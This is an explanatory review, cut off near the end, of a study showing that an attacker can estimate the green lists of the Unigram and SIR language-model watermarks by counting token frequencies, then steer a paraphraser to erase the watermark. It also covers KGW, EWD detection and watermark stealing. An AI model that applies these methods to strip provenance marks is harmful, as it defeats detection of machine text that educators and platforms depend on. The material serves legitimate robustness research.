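# Rastogi and Pruthi's study of paraphrasing attacks on language-model watermarks

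## How does a green-list watermark work, and why was it thought to survive paraphrasing?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model's operator builds into the model's choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but anyone with the key can test a passage for it and calculate the chance of a false alarm. People hope to use watermarks to spot machine-written coursework and fake reviews, and to keep machine text out of the data that trains later models.

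The obvious way to evade a watermark is to reword the text. From early 2023, researchers argued about how much rewording a watermark can survive, and two teams designed watermarks meant to survive a lot of it. In *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks* (2024), Rastogi and Pruthi, of the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, studied those two. They showed that an outsider can largely work out each watermark's hidden word preferences from samples of output, and that an existing paraphrasing model guided by those preferences cuts detection from above 90% to below 10%. Both watermarks take most of their mechanism from an older one, which Rastogi and Pruthi did not attack.

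### Nudging the choice of tokens

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model gives every token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If lᵢ is the logit of token i, the token's probability is exp(lᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(lⱼ) over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Often several continuations would do about equally well, and a watermark makes use of that freedom to choose.

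*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the older scheme, usually called KGW. Before each new token, a function of a secret key and the last k tokens seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary, commonly a half or a quarter. The software adds a fixed boost δ to the logit of every green token, then applies softmax and samples as usual. The lists change at each position because the last k tokens change. Anyone with the key can later rebuild every list from the text, without running the model.

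Since softmax works with exponentials, adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by exp(δ), or about 7.4 when δ = 2. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, its probability rises from 50% to about 88%. The boost hardly matters where the model is nearly certain. If "Obama" follows "Barack" with odds of 999 to 1 and happens to be red, the odds fall only to about 135 to 1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose to boost green tokens because a cruder version that banned red ones would sometimes have forbidden "Obama".

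However, the watermark is weak in predictable text. The passages their detector missed were typically near-copies of memorised text, or templated strings such as dates and times. The same limit applies to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a production language model from the outside. A probe for a red-green pattern needs a position where the model's choice is uncertain, because the watermark cannot shift a near-certain choice.

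### Counting the green tokens

Someone who writes without knowledge of the lists should land on green tokens at about the rate γ. The detector therefore counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens and measures how far the count exceeds chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

If T = 200 and γ = 0.5, a text would contain 100 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A text with 150 green tokens has a z-score of about 7.1, which almost never occurs by chance. If rewriting reduces the count to 120, the z-score is still about 2.8.

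Whether a z-score of 2.8 is enough for detection depends on the operator's threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate, which is the share of human texts wrongly flagged, and the true positive rate, which is the share of watermarked texts detected. At a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is near z = 2.33, or 117 green tokens out of 200, and the detector still flags the diluted text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues preferred z = 4, which requires about 128 green tokens and has a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, but misses the diluted text. Unedited text is usually well above both thresholds. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, their 200-token outputs averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the z = 4 test detected 98.4% of them.

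These error rates assume that each token is an independent draw, which is not quite true of real prose. A repeated phrase gets the same colours every time, so the actual false positive rate is slightly higher than the calculated one unless the detector skips repeats. Most later experiments avoid this problem by setting the threshold at the score that 1% of human-written texts exceed. Even a 1% false positive rate would probably lead to too many false accusations at a university, for example.

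### Why a longer window makes the mark fragile

Most tests of rewording use DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model that Krishna, Song and colleagues introduced in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same foreign novels, so it learned how different translators word the same content. It rewrites whole paragraphs, with separate controls for how much to reword and how much to reorder. The L20 setting targets a change of roughly 20% in vocabulary, and L60 targets a much larger change.

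Paraphrasing without knowledge of the watermark pushes the count of green tokens back towards chance, because each new token is green with probability γ. In KGW, each token also helps determine the green lists for the next k positions. When a token changes, the detector rebuilds different lists at those positions, so unchanged tokens there also lose their bias towards green.

Suppose a paraphraser replaces a random fifth of the tokens in the text that has 150 green tokens. A position keeps its bias only if its own token and the k tokens before it are all unchanged.

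- With one fixed list (k = 0), 80% of positions survive, which leaves about 140 green tokens and z ≈ 5.7.
- With k = 1, 64% survive: about 132 green tokens, z ≈ 4.5.
- With k = 4, only 33% survive. That leaves about 116, just short of the 117 needed at 1% false positives.

Real paraphrases do less damage than this, since they tend to change whole phrases and leave others intact, but a longer window does make the watermark more fragile. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that with a window of five tokens, a single change adds an average of 2.5 red tokens after it. They advised a window of two or three (Rastogi and Pruthi report the advice as one or two) and used a single preceding token in their own experiments.

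The window hides the lists. With k = 1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000 lists, one for each possible preceding token, and a patient observer could start to tabulate which words tend to follow which. With k = 2 there are 2.5 billion. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also proposed a partial remedy for the fragility that a wider window brings. Their rule picks just one token from the window to help set the colour, so changing any one of the k tokens disrupts a later position with probability only 1/k. The tension between hiding the lists and surviving edits remained, and the next two designs resolved it in opposite ways.

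### One list for everything, or lists that follow the meaning

In *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) removed the window of preceding tokens. Their watermark, Unigram, draws one green list from the key and uses it at every position of every text, so an edit can affect only the tokens it changes. They call this K = 1 because they count the token itself, but it is k = 0 in the notation above.

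The gain from a fixed list is clearest in an extreme case that Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked out for k = 1. A text of 1,000 tokens starts entirely green, and an adversary who knows the lists changes 200 of them as harmfully as possible. Each change can turn both its own token and the next one red, so 400 tokens turn red and z falls to about 6.3. With a fixed list, the same 200 changes turn only 200 tokens red, and z falls only to about 19. Zhao and colleagues proved more generally that Unigram is twice as robust to edits as KGW.

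That proof concerns the number of edits, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that a paraphrase can change a great many tokens and keep the meaning. The evidence for Unigram's resistance to paraphrasing comes from experiments. After DIPPER rewrote continuations of Wikipedia passages, their detector caught 72.9% of Unigram texts and 38.6% of KGW texts, at a 1% false positive rate. When ChatGPT reworded long answers to questions, the figures were 44.2% and 32.7%. Zhao and colleagues also conceded that an attacker might learn to guess a list that never changes. They judged that this would be hard in practice without access to the original model, and suggested replacing the list from time to time.

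*A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduces the second design, the semantic-invariant robust watermark (SIR). Its green and red lists still change as the text proceeds, but they depend on the meaning of the preceding text. An embedding model first turns that text into a vector, giving similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. A small trained network then converts the vector into a score for each token, almost always close to +1 or −1, and the software adds δ times that score to the token's logit. Tokens scoring near +1 are in effect green, and those near −1 are red. Detection works much as in KGW.

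The network is trained to produce similar preferences for similar contexts and clearly different ones for dissimilar contexts. It is also trained to make each token green about as often as red across contexts, so that no word is favoured overall. If both properties hold, a paraphrase leaves the meaning, and therefore the lists, roughly unchanged, while an observer who counts words over many topics sees the preferences cancel out. Both properties are learned, however, and Liu and colleagues warned that they could not guarantee that unwatermarked text would score near zero when it differed from the training material.

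They compared SIR with KGW at three window lengths. The shortest, KGW-1, in effect uses a single fixed list. The figures are the percentage of watermarked texts detected at a 1% false positive rate, with ordinary random sampling of tokens.

| Rewriting | KGW-1 (fixed list) | KGW-2 | KGW-4 | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.0 | 53.5 | 22.5 | 74.0 |
| DIPPER, L60 | 71.5 | 45.0 | 22.0 | 76.5 |
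| DIPPER, L60 with some reordering | 76.5 | 47.0 | 15.0 | 87.5 |

In these results, a long window makes the watermark less robust to paraphrasing, while SIR does at least as well as the fixed list. (With beam search, which looks for high-probability sequences instead of sampling, the fixed list did slightly better under DIPPER, at 93.0% against 89.0%.) Liu and colleagues also tried to infer the preferences for 181 common words from their frequencies, and found SIR about as hard to decipher as KGW-4. On their evidence, SIR combined the robustness of a fixed list with the secrecy of a long window. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) follow this approach in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, deriving the signal from the meaning of both the context and the candidate token, and aim to survive translation as well.

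### What the 2023 experiments seemed to settle

The belief that KGW survives paraphrasing came mostly from two sets of experiments on it. Krishna and colleagues ran DIPPER against five existing detection methods, again at 1% false positives. On text from GPT2-XL, a small model by later standards, watermark detection fell from 100% to 97.1% at L20 and 68.9% at L60, and to 57.2% when DIPPER also reordered the text heavily. DetectGPT, which looks for statistical traces of machine writing without any watermark, fell from 70.3% to 4.6%. Krishna and colleagues called watermarking the most resilient of the five, though at the strongest setting it missed more than four texts in ten. Their own proposal, which searches a database of everything the model has written, did better.

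A second paper from the KGW team, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), was more optimistic. It argued that watermarks should be judged by how much text a detector needs. People who paraphrase reuse long words and stock phrases, so the new text nearly always keeps some bias toward green tokens, and even a small bias becomes detectable in a long enough text. For a constant share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length. The diluted text above, 60% green, scores 2.8 at 200 tokens, 4 at 400 and 5.7 at 800.

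They then tested the watermark against human paraphrasers. Fourteen graduate students, competing for three $100 gift certificates, rewrote watermarked answers to remove the watermark while keeping the length and meaning. The students weakened it more than DIPPER or GPT-3.5 did, but the detector still found it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That is a strong result for essays but less useful for product reviews, which are usually much shorter, and some texts may need far more tokens than the average.

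Both teams tested rewriting done without knowledge of the green list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues explicitly assumed that a student or paraphrasing model might rewrite the text with the knowledge that a watermark exists, but without knowledge of how it forms the lists, how large the green share is or how long the window is. DIPPER's word choices likewise did not depend on colour. In an appendix, Kirchenbauer and colleagues accepted that someone with the key and a strong paraphraser could defeat the watermark, and their main defence was a window wide enough to keep the key from being discovered. Unigram has no window, and SIR's secrecy depends on what a small network has learned.

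## How much watermarked text does it take to work out the green list?

Rastogi and Pruthi reported that 200,000 tokens of watermarked output were enough to work out the green list for either Unigram or SIR, simply by counting tokens. Zhao and colleagues had expected an attacker to have trouble learning Unigram's fixed list, and Liu and colleagues had designed SIR to have no fixed list.

### What the attacker has

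The attacker in the study has two sets of text, one from the watermarked model and one by human writers. The attacker doesn't have the key, the model weights, an unwatermarked copy of the model or a detector to check guesses against. They also lack the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so they would have to count words or tokens from another tokenizer. This would probably make their estimate slightly less accurate.

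Other attacks need more access. *MarkSec* (2026), an evaluation that sorts attacks by the access they require, calls an attack "stealing" if it recovers reusable information about a watermark before someone exploits it. In several of these attacks, the attacker sends the model specially built prompts and observes which of several candidate tokens it favours. Rastogi and Pruthi's counting method needs no special prompts. They gave the model 50-token openings from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and let it write 256 more tokens. Output that other people had generated and posted might also work, provided it all carried the same watermark. The attacker needs to estimate the green list only once, because the same list works on other kinds of text.

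### A fixed preference changes word frequencies

If a watermark always favours the same tokens, those tokens appear more often than they otherwise would. The attacker compares each token's share of the watermarked text with its share of the human text, and labels the token green if its watermarked share is higher by more than a tiny margin. The attacker labels all other tokens red, including those that appear in neither text.

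A simplified case shows how large the shift can be. Take Unigram with δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, and suppose that every position is fully open to the boost, with half the probability on green tokens beforehand. The boost multiplies the weight of the green half by exp(2), or about 7.39, so the green share of the text becomes

γe^δ / (γe^δ + 1 − γ) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88

Green tokens rise from 50% of the text to 88%, so each appears about 1.76 times as often as normal. Red tokens fall from 50% to 12%, so each appears about 0.24 times as often as normal. The expected counts in 200,000 tokens of output are as follows.

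| Frequency in normal text | Count without a watermark | Count if green | Count if red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 3,520 | 480 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The attacker can easily tell whether the most common words are green or red, because chance moves a count of 2,000 by about 45 either way, while the watermark moves it by more than 1,500. The attacker can still classify a word that occurs once in 10,000 words fairly reliably. A word that occurs once in a million will most likely not appear in the sample at all, whether it is green or red, so its colour stays unknown.

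The attacker's task is harder with real text. As the "Barack Obama" example showed, the boost does little where the next word is nearly forced, so words that mostly occur in such places shift less. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' outputs at these settings, about 80% of tokens were green, which would put the typical shifts nearer 1.6 and 0.4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker has to distinguish the boost from the model's habits. If a model writes "however" more than people do, the word will look green even if it is red. Differences in topic cause the same problem, though Rastogi and Pruthi avoided much of it in their main test by taking both the prompts and the human text from OpenWebText.

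The same count would reveal almost nothing about the green lists in KGW with a window, because a word's colour changes with the preceding tokens and its overall frequency hardly changes.

A more recent experiment supports the principle on a different kind of model. *TANGO* (2026) proposes a watermark for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens across a passage instead of writing from left to right, and tests a red-green list for comparison. An attacker who ranked tokens by their shift in frequency could separate green from red with an AUC of 0.738 from 25 texts and 0.806 from 100. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen green token ranks above a randomly chosen red one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A separate run with 200 texts gave 0.817. The boost was 5 rather than 2, which makes the signal much stronger, so these results can't be used to estimate how many texts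 an attack on Unigram would need. They suggest that an attacker gets most of what is easy to learn from the first few texts, and less and less from later ones.

### Two ways to score the estimate

Rastogi and Pruthi applied Unigram and SIR to LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, with δ = 2 and γ = 0.5. For both watermarks, they reported an F1 score above 0.8 from 200,000 tokens, which is about 780 completions of 256 tokens, or roughly 150,000 English words. Replacing Unigram's list from time to time, as Zhao and colleagues suggested, would help only if the operator did it before an attacker could collect that much text, which would probably not take long with a script.

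F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Precision is the share of tokens the attacker labels green that are on the green list. Recall is the share of tokens on the green list that the attacker labels green.

The answer depends heavily on whether one counts vocabulary entries or tokens in text. The usual method counts each vocabulary entry once, so a common token matters no more than a rare one. Rastogi and Pruthi proposed a "generation-based" F1 instead, which scores the label of every token in text written by the watermarked model, so a common token counts each time it appears. Estimates of the green list made from a million tokens scored as follows.

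| | Precision | Recall | Red tokens wrongly labelled green | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram, each vocabulary entry counted once | 0.89 | 0.48 | 5% | 0.62 |
| Unigram, weighted by use | 0.96 | 0.92 | 9% | 0.93 |
| SIR, weighted by use | 0.88 | 0.80 | 24% | 0.83 |

(The "above 0.8" from 200,000 tokens must be the weighted score, since Unigram's unweighted score is only 0.62 even with five times as much text.)

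Precision is high on both measures for Unigram, and nearly all of the gap between 0.62 and 0.93 comes from recall. The attacker misses more than half of the green-list tokens in the vocabulary, but the model rarely writes most of the missed tokens. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens followed the law exactly, the most common 1,000 would make up about two-thirds of all text, so an attacker who knew only whether those 1,000 were green would be able to classify most of the tokens in a typical passage.

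This is why Rastogi and Pruthi say that the usual measure overstates a watermark's security. An F1 of 0.62 makes the attack look half-failed. Zhao and colleagues had run nearly the same count on Unigram in 2023, using 700,000 tokens from the larger LLaMA-13B, and got a similar F1 of 0.609 when the human text came from C4, a general web collection. The F1 rose to 0.755 with human answers to the same prompts and fell to 0.463 with essays by non-native English speakers, though that last sample had only 12,000 tokens. They concluded that an attacker can learn something about which tokens are green but that "it is hard to say for sure", which is fair for the whole vocabulary but misleading for the words in an ordinary paragraph.

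Labelling every token green would earn a high weighted score, a problem Rastogi and Pruthi do not discuss. Their published figures imply that about 70% of the tokens in the scored watermarked text were green, so this labelling would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.70, for an F1 of about 0.82. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence on its own, and SIR's 0.83 is barely better than labelling everything green.

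The estimate for SIR labels 80% of the green tokens and 24% of the red ones as green, whereas a rule with no information would label both at the same rate. For Unigram, the figures are 92% and 9%. The attacker has therefore learned a lot about both watermarks, and rather more about Unigram. Both estimates were good enough to bring detection below 10% when the paraphraser used them.

The choice of human text made little difference. When Rastogi and Pruthi replaced OpenWebText with news-like pages from C4, the weighted F1 was 0.92 for Unigram and 0.79 for SIR. With the same news pages and a different model, Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.95 for Unigram and 0.79 for SIR. They also repeated the Unigram estimate with green lists covering a tenth and a quarter of the vocabulary and found a gap between the weighted and unweighted scores each time.

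### Why SIR behaves like a fixed list

Counting's success on Unigram is not very surprising, and a concurrent study by Jovanović and colleagues also found that counting works on fixed lists. Its success on SIR is more surprising, because SIR's preferences are supposed to cancel out in a count over many topics.

To find the reason, Rastogi and Pruthi took pairs of contexts and measured how similar the two contexts were in meaning and how similar SIR's token preferences were after them. They used cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones). On text like SIR's training data, the preferences were similar after similar contexts and different after dissimilar ones, as designed. On text unlike the training data, the preferences were nearly the same after every context, so SIR in effect had one green list.

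SIR's design helps explain this failure. Liu and colleagues trained the small network that sets the preferences on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The training makes each token green about as often as red on average over the contexts in that collection, but nothing enforces this balance on other text. SIR also passes the network's raw scores through a very steep function to bring them close to +1 or −1. If a token's raw scores lean slightly one way on all unfamiliar text, this function could turn that lean into a full-strength preference. This last step is a guess, as Rastogi and Pruthi did not test it.

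Liu and colleagues may have found SIR so hard to decipher because of the kind of text they used. They had more text than Rastogi and Pruthi, with 2,000 generated passages of 200 tokens each (400,000 tokens in total), and the 181 common words they checked should have been the easiest to decipher. But they drew their topics from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, so they probably tested SIR on the kind of text where its preferences do vary. Rastogi and Pruthi took their samples from the open web.

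Some independent evidence also places SIR closer to Unigram than to KGW. *An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking* (2025) reports that its proposed method distorts the overall distribution of tokens less than Unigram and SIR do, but more than KGW does. If a watermark's token preferences cancelled out over many contexts, it should barely change that distribution.

A list estimated from web pages worked in the detection tests, which is puzzling because those tests used prompts from Wikipedia, where SIR's preferences should vary the most. Perhaps LLaMA's continuations of Wikipedia articles differ enough from the articles to count as unfamiliar. Or perhaps SIR's preferences overlap a good deal even on familiar text, and the attacker needs only the part that stays constant.

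Rastogi and Pruthi suspect that other watermarks with learned preferences will generalise just as badly. However, they found that the network in *Adaptive Text Watermark for Large Language Models* (2024), another scheme based on meaning, generalised better to unfamiliar text.

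## How far did detection fall, and did the text keep its meaning?

Rastogi and Pruthi used an existing paraphraser, DIPPER, without further training and changed only how it selects words. DIPPER scores every possible next token at each step, so they reversed the watermark's effect by subtracting a small amount from the logit of every token they had estimated to be green. If "film" and "movie" both fit and "film" is on the estimated green list, the adjusted DIPPER is more likely to write "movie". If only one word fits, it usually writes that word even if it is on the list.

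For the main test, Rastogi and Pruthi generated 500 watermarked texts by giving LLaMA-7B 50-token prompts from Wikipedia and having it write 200 more tokens for each. The human text was the next 200 tokens of the real articles. The figures are the percentage of watermarked texts detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Rewriting | Unigram | SIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary DIPPER, L20 | 88.7 | 45.5 |
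| Ordinary DIPPER, L60 | 62.8 | 24.0 |
| Green-list-aware DIPPER, L20 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| Green-list-aware DIPPER, L60 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

### How much of the fall comes from the green list?

Detection of the Unigram watermark fell almost completely at the mild setting. Ordinary L20 rewriting lowers detection by about 11 points, and using the green list lowers it by another 85.

For SIR, DIPPER alone lowers detection from 93.3% to 24.0% at L60, without any knowledge of the watermark. That is more than three-quarters of the total fall, and using the green list accounts for the remaining 20 points. The claim that detection falls "from above 90% to below 10%" is therefore true of SIR but overstates how much the green list contributes.

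SIR did surprisingly badly against ordinary paraphrasing, given that Liu and colleagues had found it about as robust as a fixed list. Rastogi and Pruthi do not discuss the discrepancy. The detection threshold may be the cause. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that some human texts might score high on unfamiliar material. If they do, the detector needs a higher threshold and misses more paraphrases. This is only a guess, but it would also explain why SIR missed nearly 7% of texts that nobody had rewritten.

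The Unigram results mostly rule out the possibility that the penalty lowers detection only because it makes DIPPER change more words. Ordinary L60 rewriting and green-list-aware L20 rewriting stay about equally close to the original in meaning (0.90 and 0.87 on P-SP, an automatic similarity score), yet the detector catches 62.8% of the L60 texts and 3.2% of the L20 texts. The study did not include a run with a penalty on randomly chosen tokens, which would have settled the point.

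### Other models, prompts and detectors

Rastogi and Pruthi repeated the test with two other models, two smaller green lists and two other sources of prompts, arXiv papers and BookSum (a dataset for summarising long narratives). They ran the stronger green-list-aware setting only on Wikipedia prompts. All figures are again detection rates at 1% false positives.

| Watermark and change to the test | No rewriting | Ordinary L60 | Aware L20 | Aware L60 |
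|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram, Pythia-1.4B | 99.4 | 81.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Unigram, Mistral 7B | 98.4 | 64.6 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Unigram, γ = 0.25 | 99.0 | 65.2 | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Unigram, γ = 0.1 | 97.0 | 49.2 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Unigram, arXiv prompts | 100 | 57.2 | 2.4 | – |
| Unigram, BookSum prompts | 99.8 | 92.0 | 9.8 | – |
| SIR, Pythia-1.4B | 100 | 69.3 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| SIR, Mistral 7B | 83.3 | 25.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
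| SIR, arXiv prompts | 98.6 | 23.1 | 2.6 | – |
| SIR, BookSum prompts | 99.3 | 39.1 | 16.8 | – |

Detection fell sharply in every case, but not always to "below 10%". Mild rewriting left it above 10% in four of these ten cases, the highest being 16.8% for SIR on BookSum. Strong rewriting brought detection below 5% in every case where Rastogi and Pruthi tried it.

A smaller green list seems to help the defender slightly. With γ = 0.1, 200 tokens of human text contain about 20 green tokens, and the z-test reaches the 1% threshold at about 30. The attacker must therefore keep the green share below 15%, and a few green words that the estimate missed can be enough to get the text detected. But a smaller list also makes the watermark weaker against ordinary paraphrasing, with detection at L60 of 49.2%, compared with 62.8% for the standard list.

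A better detector did not help either. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, proposed a detector called EWD that gives more weight to positions where the model had a real choice of words. If Wᵢ is the weight of position i, which rises with the uncertainty of the model's prediction there, the score becomes

z′ = (sum of Wᵢ over green tokens − γ ΣWᵢ) / √(γ(1−γ) ΣWᵢ²)

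With equal weights this is the ordinary z-score. The change matters most for predictable text such as code, where most positions only add noise. Lu and colleagues calculated that, at a threshold of z = 2, the ordinary test would miss 84.1% of very predictable 200-token texts and EWD would miss 33.4%.

In Rastogi and Pruthi's tests, EWD detected 93.2% of texts after ordinary L60 rewriting, compared with 62.8% for Unigram's own detector. Once DIPPER had the green list, EWD's detection rate fell to 9.0% at L20 and 0.2% at L60. Rastogi and Pruthi do not say which green lists they used with EWD, but a fall this large suggests a fixed one. Detection probably fell so far because EWD gives the most weight to positions with several acceptable words, where the watermark is easy to add but an attacker can just as easily replace a green word with a red one.

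### One watermark lost much less

The green list had less effect on Adaptive Text Watermark, the other meaning-based scheme that Rastogi and Pruthi tested. It cut detection from 67.2% to 57.2% at L20 and from 43.5% to 33.7% at L60.

Like SIR, the scheme uses a trained network to turn the meaning of the preceding text into a set of favoured tokens. But it uses a small separate language model to find predictable positions, which it leaves unmarked, and it multiplies the logits of favoured tokens by 1 + δ instead of adding a fixed amount. Rastogi and Pruthi credit the network, which handles unfamiliar text better than SIR's does. Its training may be part of the reason, since it increased the distances between unlike sentences to make their sets of favoured tokens differ more. The unmarked positions should also make the word counts less informative. Rastogi and Pruthi did not test these causes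 separately, and they do not report how accurate their estimated list was for this scheme.

*Adaptive Text Watermark for Large Language Models* reports a security test with a similar result. The test made the attack easier than it would be in practice by holding the meaning fixed, so the favoured (green) tokens never changed. The attacker guessed that the 50 most frequent of 181 common words in the output were green. These guesses were right 96.3% of the time for a fixed list like Unigram's and 57.1% of the time for the adaptive scheme. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

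Another argument in that paper is weaker. The designers report that only 49.9% of the tokens in their paraphrased text are green, and conclude that the text has no noticeable bias for an attacker to find. However, they also report that 70.7% of positions carried the watermark and that 70.6% of the tokens at those positions were green. Multiplying the two gives 49.9%, so they seem to have counted every token at an unmarked position as not green. If half of those tokens were green, the true share would be closer to 65%.

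Adaptive Text Watermark also resists estimation better than it resists paraphrasing. Ordinary L60 rewriting hid more than half of its texts, a worse result than Unigram's in the same test. The adaptive method's designers had found it slightly more robust than a fixed list, detecting 77.9% of texts against 67.0% after GPT-3.5 reworded text from a different model. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the set-up. Rastogi and Pruthi call the method considerably more robust than Unigram and SIR. That is true against an attacker who has estimated the green list, though such an attacker still gets two in three watermarked texts past the detector at L60.

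### Did the rewritten text still say the same thing?

The text mostly kept its meaning, judging by an automatic score called P-SP, but the strongest rewriting came close to the limit. P-SP averages learned vectors for the parts of each text, then compares the two averages. For Unigram, the median scores after ordinary rewriting were 0.95 at L20 and 0.90 at L60, falling to 0.87 and 0.78 when DIPPER avoided green tokens. For SIR, the median scores when DIPPER avoided green tokens were 0.88 at L20 and 0.81 at L60.

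Earlier work treats meaning as preserved when the score is above 0.76. This threshold comes from Krishna and colleagues, who found that pairs of human translations of the same passage averaged 0.76, while random paragraphs from the same book averaged 0.09. A score of 0.78 therefore means that two texts are about as similar as two human translations of the same passage, which is acceptable for a novel but perhaps not for a chemistry answer.

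The 0.78 score is also a median, so half of the texts scored below it, and many of those may be below the 0.76 threshold. Krishna and colleagues reported the share of texts that met that threshold, which was 96.9% for ordinary L60 rewriting of text from GPT2-XL. Rastogi and Pruthi give no such share, so readers can't tell from their paper how many rewrites both evaded the detector and kept the meaning, as an attacker would need.

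P-SP can miss serious errors too. Because it averages token embeddings, a sentence that swaps who sued whom should score almost the same as the original. No human judged the texts in this study. Krishna and colleagues asked three English teachers and editors to rate ordinary DIPPER rewrites, 20 per setting. The raters found the meaning nearly or approximately equivalent in 95% of ratings at L20 but only 70% at L60, and they noticed that strong rewriting sometimes changed invented names or dropped content. Those rewrites were made without a penalty on green tokens. The penalty makes DIPPER more likely to alter names that contain green tokens, so the share of equivalent ratings for green-list-aware L60 text would probably be below 70%.

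Rastogi and Pruthi also measured perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a text is to another language model (here LLaMA-13B). Lower values usually mean smoother prose, though fluent text can still be wrong. Perplexity was 14.5 for the original Unigram text, 10.5 after ordinary L60 rewriting, and 11.1 after rewriting with the green list, so the green-list penalty barely affected fluency.

The mild setting, L20, is more worrying for anyone relying on Unigram. The texts lose little meaning, with a median of 0.87, yet the detector catches only 3.2% of them. L60 lowers detection by another three percentage points, but the texts lose much more meaning.

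### Would longer text bring the watermark back?

The detector flags 0.2% of the rewritten texts, about one in 500, and wrongly flags 1% of human texts, about five in 500. This difference could be chance, but it also appears at a looser threshold, where the detector flags 1.9% of the rewritten texts and 10% of human texts. After DIPPER's paraphrasing, the text contains slightly fewer green tokens than human writing does.

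Kirchenbauer and colleagues had argued that a detector can still find the watermark in paraphrased text if it has enough of that text. They found that after ordinary paraphrasing, the AUC for telling watermarked texts from human ones was over 0.85 at 200 tokens and over 0.9 at 600. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) also reports that detection improves sharply with length. But the argument holds only if the paraphrased text still contains at least slightly more green tokens than expected by chance. If it contains fewer, more text strengthens the evidence against a watermark.

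The detection rates give a rough idea of how far the rewritten texts lean away from green tokens. If their scores spread about as widely as those of human texts, rates of 0.2% and 1.9% correspond to average z-scores of about −0.5 and −0.8, or 47% to 48% green tokens. At 47.5%, a 200-token text would have 95 green tokens where chance gives 100, so z = −5/7.07, or about −0.7. An 800-token text would have 380 where chance gives 400, so z = −20/14.1, or about −1.4. The longer text would look less watermarked, so extra length would not help this detector. All of this is an inference from the published rates, since Rastogi and Pruthi tested only 200-token texts.

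It also applies only to the strong setting on Unigram. After mild rewriting, the detector still flagged 3.2% of Unigram texts at the 1% threshold and 13.4% at the 10% threshold, which suggests a slight excess of green tokens. Longer texts would in principle be easier to detect, but by the same rough method an average text would need at least 5,000 tokens to reach the 1% threshold. SIR keeps more of its signal after mild rewriting and might need only 1,400 to 5,300 tokens, which a long essay could reach.

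An operator could also look for text with suspiciously few green tokens. If 47.5% of tokens are green, a test that flags unusually high or low scores, with a total false positive rate of 1%, would need about 2,700 tokens to detect the average text.

### What the tests left out

All three language models had between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a later study of green-list detection, uses Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, with texts of 300 to 1,500 tokens. Newer models could make the attack harder or easier. A model that is more certain of its next word leaves less room for a watermark, which makes the green list harder to estimate but the watermark easier to erase.

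Rastogi and Pruthi acknowledge that they did not test watermarks that act on the random draw of each token without changing the logits. They also did not study how well people could remove a watermark by hand using an estimated list. They note that rewriting text with a model as large as DIPPER takes a lot of computing power.

Rastogi and Pruthi do not say how many tokens the list that DIPPER used in the main results came from, whether 200,000, a million or some other number. 200,000 tokens may well be enough, but the paper has no plot of detection against sample size to show this.

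## Does the result carry over to other watermarks, including those now in use?

Rastogi and Pruthi attacked watermarks that favour the same, or nearly the same, tokens from one text to the next. Green lists that change are harder to learn, but they don't always stop an attacker. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, reported that for under $50 an attacker could learn enough about several leading watermarks to forge or remove them, with an average success rate above 80%. Their main target was SelfHash, a version of KGW that sets each token's colour from the three preceding tokens and the token itself. Researchers had thought SelfHash was safe from this kind of attack.

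### Learning a list that keeps changing

The attack on SelfHash also relies on counting, but here the attacker counts how often a token appears soon after certain other tokens, and compares this with text from an open model without a watermark. A combination that is much more common in the watermarked text probably ends in a green token. This is easier than SelfHash's window suggests, because a single token in the window largely determines the colour. The attacker can therefore learn from partial matches without seeing every possible combination.

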